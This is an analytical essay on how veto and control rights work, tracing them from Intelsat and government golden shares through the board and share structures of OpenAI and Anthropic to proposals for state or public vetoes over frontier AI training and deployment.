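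In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company, and its investors received shares in exchange for their stakes. The cap, the Board votes and the rule about three allies no longer applied to decisions about the satellites. Shareholders could sell, and private equity firms bought the company in 2005. It now belongs to the Luxembourg satellite operator SES.

Governments kept a much smaller body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. It has 149 member states and monitors the company's public service commitments, which included temporary price protection for some poor countries. It does not choose satellites, set general prices or decide who owns the company.

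Poor countries had enough votes in the old Assembly to block the change if they had voted together. But blocking it would not have stopped the largest users from moving their traffic to cables and private satellites. The remaining members would then have had votes over a shrinking network, and each would have faced higher costs.

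## Golden shares and entrenched charters in companies, including AI developers

Governments that sell state companies have often kept a golden share, which gives them some say over who can own the company. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, use special shares to make it harder for investors to make the company drop its stated mission. These shares give power over the board of directors to a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and to a trust at Anthropic.

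### How one share blocks all the others

Shareholders in a British company can normally change its articles, the rules it runs by, with three quarters of the votes. A golden share lets the government block changes to a few of these clauses. The government keeps one share, usually with a face value of £1, and the articles treat any change to the protected clauses as a change to the rights of that share, so it needs the holder's written consent. If one clause says that nobody may own more than 15% of the company, shareholders with 99% of the votes cannot lift the limit for a buyer they favour unless a minister agrees.

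Margaret Thatcher's government kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s, mainly to prevent unwelcome takeovers. The American government took one in US Steel in 2025.

| Company | What the share could block | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britoil (1982) | A takeover, since the share could outvote all others if anyone sought control | Ministers threatened to use it against BP, then let BP buy the company in 1988 |
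| Jaguar (1984) | Any holding above 15%, until the end of 1990 | Ministers gave it up in 1989 and Ford bought Jaguar |
| British Aerospace, now BAE Systems (1985) | Any foreign holding above 15%, and changes to rules on directors' nationality | The government kept the share |
| BAA, an airport operator (1987) | Any holding above 15%, and the sale of a major airport | European judges ruled against it in 2003 |
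| US Steel (2025) | Closing plants, moving jobs or production abroad, cutting promised investment, leaving Pittsburgh, changing its name | The company reversed a plan to wind down work at an Illinois plant |

BP got Britoil by giving ministers assurances about jobs and investment in Scotland, so the golden share worked as a bargaining tool. Jaguar's managers were discussing a partnership with General Motors and expected the 15% limit under their company's golden share to protect them for another 14 months, but the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that the government would not insist on it. A golden share leaves the decision to the minister, and the managers, workers and towns that hope to benefit from it cannot make the minister refuse a buyer.

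### What European judges accepted

European Union law lets investors move capital freely between member states, and a golden share can deter them. The European Court of Justice ruled on several cases on the same day in June 2002. It rejected a French rule that required a minister's approval before anyone could hold more than a tenth, a fifth or a third of the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because investors could not tell on what grounds the minister might refuse. It upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies because the Belgian minister could object only to particular transactions, such as a sale of pipelines, had 21 days to do so, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

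Britain lost the BAA case the following year. It had argued that the limit was ordinary company law, which buyers accepted when they bought the shares, but the court replied that the state had created the limit and that the limit deterred investors. A group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

A German law of 1960 capped any Volkswagen shareholder's votes at 20%, gave the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony seats on the supervisory board, and required 80% of the votes for major decisions, rather than the usual 75%. After the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2007, parliament repealed the cap and the reserved seats but kept the 80% rule. In 2013 the court found that this complied with its ruling. Lower Saxony can still block major decisions because it holds about 20% of the votes. Unlike a golden share, this veto requires a large investment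 in the company.

### The American share in US Steel

In January 2025 President Joe Biden blocked the sale of US Steel to the Japanese company Nippon Steel. President Donald Trump allowed it in June, in return for a national security agreement and a golden share that carries no right to profits. Trump holds the share's power to consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments hold it afterwards. The president can also appoint one director.

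That September, US Steel planned to stop sending steel slabs to its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the roughly 800 workers. A plant with a full payroll was arguably not closed, so the wording of the golden share might not have covered the plan. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that Trump would block the plan anyway, and the company dropped it without a formal veto.

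Any list of blocked decisions will omit some, as this one did, and here a determined holder blocked an omitted decision with a telephone call. The workers benefited, but neither they nor their union, which had opposed the sale, can invoke the share. A president who wanted a favour from US Steel could let the plant close. American law also has no general equivalent of the European conditions, which require a government to state its grounds in advance and defend them in court.

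### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No shareholder had the legal power to overrule them.

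Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and investors pressed the directors to reverse their decision. Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The law supported the board, but the practical conditions that make a decision hard to reverse favoured Altman. Employees could leave with their expertise, and Microsoft already had the computers and broad rights to use OpenAI's technology. If the employees had left, the directors would soon have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Employees also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

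However, this was an unusually bad attempt to use the power. The directors gave almost no explanation, even to the staff, and had not prepared Microsoft or most senior managers. A law firm's review later found that they had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Directors who could describe a specific danger might have kept more people on their side. Dismissing Altman also put every employee's shares at risk. Delaying one model would put much less at risk, so staff and investors would have less reason to resist.

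### The foundation's powers since 2025

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities, and both investigated. OpenAI revised the plan, and in October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business.

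The foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. Under California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs its written approval to

- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- merge, or sell the material assets of the company and its subsidiaries taken as a whole;
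- issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of share that carry a vote on directors;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N shares.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This narrower power resembles one the directors lacked in 2023, the ability to stop one product without dismissing anybody. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

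The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The attorney general cannot simply refuse a change, but the notice gives the office time to go to court. A San Francisco court hears disputes under the memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing. A later attorney general could therefore release OpenAI from it without consulting the public that the charity exists to serve. Delaware's own conditions include advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

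The memorandum leaves some ways around these controls. The rule on new voting shares exempts Class B shares, including those issued for an acquisition. This suggests that Class B shares carry some vote on directors, perhaps on removing them, because the foundation has the "sole" power only to appoint. The committee reviews models at OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", so a joint venture that OpenAI did not control might escape review. Licensing one important model to a partner might not count as selling the company's assets as a whole. The foundation's board could also give up its Class N shares altogether, whereas the Turkish Cypriots could not give up their guarantees in 1960. The board's legal duty to the mission limits that choice, and a surrender would presumably count as a change of control that required notice.

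A more immediate weakness is that most of the same people can sit on both boards. Within a year of the restructuring, only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to stay off the company's board. The others may supervise decisions they helped to make. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably one attempt to do so, though its failure supports his point that the foundation has little real control.

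The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the original plan, is more favourable. It counts 20 concessions and calls the result a "substantial improvement", but maintains that the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's charitable purpose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that the concessions would keep charitable assets for their intended use and put safety first.

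OpenAI argued mainly that it could not raise enough money under the old rules, which capped investors' returns. The Japanese investor SoftBank had reserved the right to halve a planned $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The argument is credible, and it also shows that investors who could withhold money had great influence over the safeguards meant to restrain them.

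### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation, and created its Long-Term Benefit Trust two years later. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is designed so that its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and can balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. The trustees choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect four of the company's seven directors.

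In 2026 Anthropic also asked its shareholders to approve a special class for its seven founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The company completed its first public sale of shares on 20 November, at $83 each (Anthropic (2026)). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier, sets out five classes:

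| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote a share, on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

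Class T, F and E shares carry no claim on profits. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders together own roughly a tenth of it while controlling just over half of the general vote.

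Anthropic cannot dilute the power of the founders or the trust by issuing new shares. The founders keep 50.1% until fewer than three of them have belonged to their company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, and it covers a majority of the authorised seats, so adding board seats would not reduce it to a minority.

### How firm is the trust's majority?

One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote (凤凰网, *Anthropic上市在即*, 2026). The trust therefore fills three seats on its own, the founders can fill three, and the employees may decide who holds the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

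The founders also have a say in starting such a challenge. Nasdaq, which lists the shares, normally requires an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, the co-founder Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which can contest the trust's choices.

An empty board seat left Anthropic's trust without the majority it had a right to. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post analysing the charter then in force (loops, 2026). The remaining directors were three chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under that charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke most ties.

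### The shareholders' power to change the trust

Anthropic said from the start that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the arrangement in 2023 called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". The case for this failsafe is reasonable because the structure was new, the trustees chose one another, and investors had to trust people who would lose nothing if the company failed.

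*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replies that a trust meant to resist stockholders is worth little if they can abolish it when it resists them. Much therefore depends on how large a share of stockholders must agree to abolish it. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which covers an earlier charter, found that changing the clauses on the trust required a special level of shareholder support and 75% of the board. On a board of seven, 75% would mean six directors, at least three of them chosen by the trust.

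By September 2026 the charter had no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. A writer called loops inferred that the override provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and called on the company to release it. If so, the public charter was a poor guide to who could remove the protection. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) made a similar complaint about undisclosed terms a few days before the company filed to go public.

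If the failsafe counts votes in the same way as ordinary resolutions, the founders' new share would let them block any attempt to use it. Outside investors could never reach a supermajority alone, because they cannot hold more than 49.9% of the votes. To alter the trust themselves, the founders would need nearly 17 percentage points from other shareholders to reach two thirds, or about 25 to reach three quarters. The trust would then be safer from investors than it was in 2023 but more dependent on the founders. Anthropic's filing, as KSL quotes it, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

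### What the trustees can see and stop

The trust has no power like the OpenAI committee's right to halt a release. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz wrote that the trust could block important decisions, but the charter examined by loops entitled it to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. The trust would then have to act through the directors it had chosen. If they disagreed, the trustees could replace them, but that would take longer than halting a release.

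Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees have the right expertise, and thinks the trust resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. In October its four members were a global health executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. They are well placed to notice if the company is badly run, but may have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to judge whether a model is dangerous.

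Moving assets would not easily get around the structure. Delaware law requires the board and the shareholders to approve a sale of substantially all of a company's assets, and counts a subsidiary's assets as the parent's. Anthropic could, without a shareholder vote, move a model into a subsidiary it owned, but the same board would still control it. A licence to an outside company is harder to monitor, which makes the trust's right to notice of transfers valuable. KSL reports that even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

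However, someone would have to enforce those provisions. The public is supposed to benefit from Anthropic's mission but cannot sue over it. In a listed public benefit corporation, shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public purpose if they together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so many investment funds could bring a case. Most would be more likely to sue over lost profits than over a reckless release. According to the lawyers' 2023 account, the trust agreement also allowed the company and some long-standing groups of stockholders to enforce it. Anthropic has no published agreement with an attorney general like the one OpenAI has.

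The employee vote gives Anthropic's staff a formal version of the influence that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. They could overturn the trust's choice for one seat without threatening to resign, and a vote would do less damage than a mass departure. But Anthropic chose trustees with no financial interest in the company so that money would not affect their judgement, and many of the employees who can overrule them own its shares.

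## Proposals to give states or publics a veto over frontier AI

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the power to stop a dangerous model belongs to directors, trustees and, in practice, staff. Several proposals would give part of that power to governments or the public. They cover frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and two kinds of system developers hope to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Superintelligence would be much better than people at every kind of thinking. No government had put any of these proposals into effect by early December 2026.

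The effect of a veto over frontier AI depends on what happens when nobody agrees. A veto holder can stop a developer from training a large model if training requires permission, but if developers may train freely until governments agree on a limit, the holder can use the veto to block that limit.

### Nine founders and one majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", in which the United States and eight allies would build AGI together and ban frontier training outside the project. The allies would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

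The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan would reserve 10% for countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States could make it alone with its 52%. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The United States could block a major decision alone, and so could any four of the other founders, who together might hold as little as 7% or 8% of the equity. Either the intelligence partners or the chip suppliers could do so without the other group. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the design deliberately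 limits other countries' influence to a few decisions, which makes it easier for the United States to accept.

The list of major decisions includes choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, and releasing its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Four allies could block a dangerous deployment or release. But the list omits starting a training run, so the United States could presumably order one alone, and its allies could object only to what happened to the finished model.

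On two other subjects, the American veto can block restrictions. Limits on the AI's values are a major decision, and Forethought wants them to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country. The United States could reject such a limit, and the draft does not make training wait until the founders settle the question. Enforcement is also a major decision, so the allies could not vote to punish the United States for breaking the rules unless it voted with them.

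Countries outside the founding group get much less. Half of the reserved 10% of equity is split equally between countries, and the other half is split by population. If about 190 countries qualified, Ethiopia would get roughly 0.11% of the equity, close to its 0.09% of the votes at the IMF. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1%.

### Shares that nobody has bought

The plan does not define what counts as two thirds of the votes while some shares are unsold or belong to companies. That definition determines whether the United States needs anyone else's votes.

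| Shares that count as votes | Total | American share | Could the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

If the reserved shares carry votes, the second row describes the project on its first day, before anyone has bought a share. It also describes a later stage in which companies have bought every share on offer. The third row applies if the reserved shares carry no votes. That is possible because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, but not for the other countries that receive those shares.

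In both of these cases, the allies' veto depends entirely on the rule about six founders, but the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the vote. As written, the treaty could let the United States deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty without the support of any ally. The omission is probably an oversight, since the main text states the rule clearly.

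Two thirds could also mean two thirds of all equity, including shares that cannot vote. Because 23% of the shares are non-voting, members holding a little over 10% of the equity could then block a major decision. A final treaty would have to specify which reading applies, and this matters more to the allies than a few extra percentage points of equity.

### Kill switches and divided weights

Forethought adds physical safeguards to stop the United States from taking over the project's data centres once AGI exists, since the allies could not outvote it on enforcement. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of the key material,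 so that nobody could read the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed.

If an American government sent troops into the data centres on its territory, it could not use the encrypted weights in storage without the help of five allies. A model in use is harder to protect, because the chips running it need to read the weights. The allies would have to shut the model down before American engineers extracted the weights. A switch that sends a stop signal would fail if someone cut the cable first. A better design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received fresh permission, so that cutting the cable would shut them down too.

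Even a successful shutdown would leave the United States with the buildings, the chips and most of the engineers. The country would lose the current model, the computing power abroad and its allies' cooperation. That might delay it by many months, which would be a serious setback if a rival were close but a small one otherwise.

Secret copying is a worse problem, because the allies would not know they needed to use the switch. The project would hire a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose staff would be subject to American law. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out of a protected system. The United States could then run the copy on chips outside the project while continuing to vote as usual. Inspections of other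 large data centres might reveal this, but the switches and divided keys would not.

The plan does not settle whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one leader could, New Zealand, with perhaps 2% of the equity, could stop the whole project, which is far more power than its vote gives it. Hackers would also have nine leaders to target. Requiring several leaders to act together would make accidents less likely, but it would slow the response to a seizure, when speed matters most. Either way, an ally would hesitate to disable a system its own economy relied on, particularly if American troops also defended its borders.

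### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, wants a halt instead of a shared project. In November 2025, its staff published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would give control to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, that would act only by consensus. Each member could also veto decisions of the treaty's technical staff.

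The proposals limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many, so the ban would cover models that already exist. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, so either country's inspectors could block them. Forethought's limit for training outside its project is 10²⁷, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

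For these medium-sized runs, a veto stops development. A veto also stops development when a council member wants to raise the limits, because the ban stays in force until both countries agree to relax it. But lowering a limit also requires consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff can tighten the rules immediately, though the change lapses after 30 days if either country objects.

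A veto on tightening matters because a fixed limit on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 81 times as much computation today. The treaty tries to prevent this by banning research into better methods, but a country that wanted weaker limits could veto every update and wait for methods to improve. Parties that block Bosnia's state budget benefit from inflation in the same way.

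This treaty would give China a stronger veto than Forethought's plan would give any of America's allies. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so China was the weaker party, but not by much. Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centres, and China could resume its own development if the United States evicted them. That makes the veto reasonably enforceable as long as China stays close behind. No other country would have a veto. The council could invite other countries to its debates and might later admit some as members, presumably only if both existing members agreed.

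### Rules built into chips

Aarne and Petrie propose attaching a tamper-resistant security processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders how someone had used the chip, or block computations that broke agreed rules, such as training a very large model that had not passed safety tests. A group of major states, called approvers, would have to sign any new set of rules electronically before the chips would accept it. Each set would expire after a limited period, such as three months.

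The effect of withholding a signature depends on what the chips do when the current rules expire.

| After the rules expire | What one approver's refusal stops |
|---|---|
| The chips shut down | Almost all use of them, including ordinary business |
| A majority of approvers can extend the old rules | Any change, including new restrictions |
| The chips return to a limited set of permitted uses | Frontier research, while small or already approved uses continue |

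Aarne and Petrie recommend something like the second arrangement as a simple start, because it prevents one state from holding the world's computers hostage. But a single approver could then block any new safety rule, so the state most willing to take risks would in effect decide how strict the rules were. Adding approvers would usually make the rules looser.

The third arrangement uses a "baseline ruleset", which its proponents compare to a bill of rights. The ruleset would be entrenched in the hardware, so no later majority could take away the computations it permits. It would also make a veto on frontier research less disruptive, since hospitals and banks could keep running approved models during a dispute. But its proponents expect it to be very hard to build in early versions. Major states might also refuse a system that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely.

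Smaller countries could act together as one approver. In theory, this would give them a veto that needs no court or army to enforce it, because the chips would reject any rules the group had not signed. The veto would also survive a shift in power better than a promise would. A state that wanted to escape it could start making ordinary chips again, but building enough of them would take time, and others could respond.

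The same feature can hurt honest members. A state that secretly finds a way around the security processor can refuse to sign any changes, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer follows. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies what each side is doing would probably be more stable. If one side broke it, the other could stop complying the same day. But this stability depends on mutual retaliation, and a country with no frontier programme of its own would have little to retaliate with.

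### Public support as a condition

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. They said the ban should last until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Scher et al.).

Under that rule, developing superintelligence would be illegal until the public supported it, so people would not need to organise or win a vote to prevent it. In this respect the demand is stronger than most minority vetoes, which somebody has to invoke.

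The statement's condition is weaker in every other respect. It does not specify who would measure public support, how much would be enough, or whether Americans could consent on behalf of Nigerians. A government that wanted to proceed could cite a favorable poll. A national referendum would be harder to manipulate, but it would give a veto only to the majority of one country, not to its minorities or anyone abroad.

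Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a version of this ban in practice. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a long record of success in making AI systems safe, agreement on the methods, controls on misuse and a carefully monitored international project, but not public support. The American and Chinese governments would decide. An elected American government might consult its voters first, but Chinese citizens would have no comparable way to refuse.

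### Amodei's plan for a government veto

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving the American government more control over frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the frontier's overall pace. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen 2026) reports that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government would also be able to block training or releases.

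This would be an absolute, legally binding veto over companies, but officials would hold it and would not have to use it. Like the minister with a golden share in Jaguar, an administration that favoured rapid development could let everything through. People in other countries would have no say, and American voters could replace that administration only at the next election, which might be too late to stop a particular model.

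Two other parts of the plan would spread power more widely. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A state legislature could then restrict companies within its jurisdiction even if the federal government would not, although companies might move their training elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly caused. Victims could then seek compensation after the harm, but they would have no right to stop a company beforehand.

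David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. As VandeHei and Allen report, he argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance while the many firms that make small custom models could not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but also distrusts Amodei's role. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one.

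Sacks's point about costs is reasonable for audits and paperwork. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but that might also exempt small models that anyone can download and alter, which VandeHei and Allen note also worry safety advocates. The cost objection is less convincing against the power to block training and the 60-to-90-day wait, which would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

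Sacks had made a simpler objection in September, asking why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They do not need it, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Lotz reports that Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone loses its place to a competitor. A law that binds all the companies would remove this disadvantage, at least inside the United States.

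The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but no law had followed by the start of December. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill from the new Congress would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding one takes two thirds of each house. If all 100 senators vote, the president and 34 of them can therefore block a restriction that everyone else in Congress wants. This is the strongest veto that anyone now holds over American AI policy, and it protects the freedom to develop AI.

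### If one country gets far ahead

All these arrangements need a penalty for breaking them that still works after power has shifted, and advanced AI could remove that penalty. A country with AI far beyond anyone else's might need no foreign researchers, defend itself against any cyberattack and eventually make its own chips. Forethought accepts that if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Its former partners' votes would then matter only if it chose to respect them.

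Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when two rival states would stay in an agreement. Each state weighs the present balance of power against its chance of winning a race that risks catastrophe for both. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in the agreement if winning is worth about one and a half times the present balance and the state that breaks away first has at most a 75% chance of winning.

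The result depends heavily on that 75%. Let *w* be the value of winning, with the present balance worth 1, *p* the chance of winning for the first state to break away, and *c* the risk of catastrophe. If losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking away pays when

(1 − *c*) × *w* × *p* > 1.

| Value of winning | First state's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe needed to deter it |
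|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 30% |
| 3 | 95% | 65% |

A decisive lead raises both the chance and the value of winning, so only a much greater fear of disaster would hold the agreement together. Leaders who think their AI is under control will not have that fear. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought it implausible that a state could gain such a lead before others noticed and responded, because near-instant verification would leave it only hours. Their judgement looks less secure now that an AI company's chief executive wants a legal speed limit on systems that build their own successors.

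The most common reply is to act early. Aarne and Petrie argue that countries falling behind should be wary of a promise that the leader will respect their sovereignty, because these countries will be too weak to hold the leader to it by the time unforeseen weapons appear. Such countries may do better to use their current economic and military strength to demand a lasting balance of power. Forethought similarly advises smaller democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, as the Europeans did over satellites.

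Acting early is politically difficult. Forethought thinks the United States is likelier to join if its leaders expect AI to improve itself explosively, but that they probably won't expect this. The allies' bargaining power is therefore greatest when the fewest people see a reason to use it. The draft treaty is also temporary, which undoes some of the advantage of acting early. The parties must agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. When Intelsat's members renegotiated its terms, the American lead in satellites was shrinking, and the United States gave up its majority. After AGI, the American lead might be growing, and US partners would be negotiating from their weakest position.

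Another reply relies on chips, because no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan, South Korea and Germany could withhold other supplies. Because factories take years to build, this pressure would probably last longer than the pressure from a ban on selling AI services or sending researchers. But it affects future chips more than those already installed, which would keep working unless they needed regular permission. Forethought's plan would weaken the pressure further, because part of the plan's appeal to the United States is a guaranteed supply of chips and a large expansion in production. The plan also excludes Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, from the founding members, in the hope of making China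 more willing to join.

The remaining reply is to spread capability so that no country gets a decisive lead. Several states might train comparable models, or hold working copies of a shared one. Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI", a rival programme that other democracies could threaten to build. A credible rival would protect them more than a vote would. But it would also create more places where a model could escape, leak or fall into the hands of a reckless government, which is what a shared project with a monopoly on frontier training is meant to prevent. Dividing the data centres among the founders is a partial compromise, since it spreads the machines but keeps a single programme.

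The leading country has its own reason to take these replies seriously. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats other states might make if the United States pursued AGI alone. Aarne and Petrie, drawing on Fearon, argue that a state that is strong today but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to fight while it still can. Granting a veto that its rivals trust could be a smaller burden for the leader than defending every data centre.

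### Deadlock and states that never join

A party with a veto over safety rules can use it to bargain for something else, as Turkish Cypriots used their veto on taxes to press for government jobs. An approver might refuse to sign an urgent update to the chips until its partners lowered a tariff. Forethought limits this risk by letting the United States decide most questions alone, so the allies have no veto over them. In the draft superintelligence treaty, a deadlock leaves the ban in force. Its drafters want that result, but the longer two governments fail to agree on any change, the stronger the case for leaving the treaty will seem to each of them.

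Countries outside an agreement also make every veto inside it riskier to use. If four founders delayed a model for a year, a state outside the agreement could use the year to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a joint American and Chinese halt would give way to the next competitor within a couple of years unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. They propose denying chips to countries that stay out, then imposing sanctions, and finally acting directly to disrupt a dangerous project. Forethought proposes cutting uncooperative countries off from AI trade and offering the others cheap access to models and a share of the profits. A small country could therefore face heavy penalties under rules it had no power to block.

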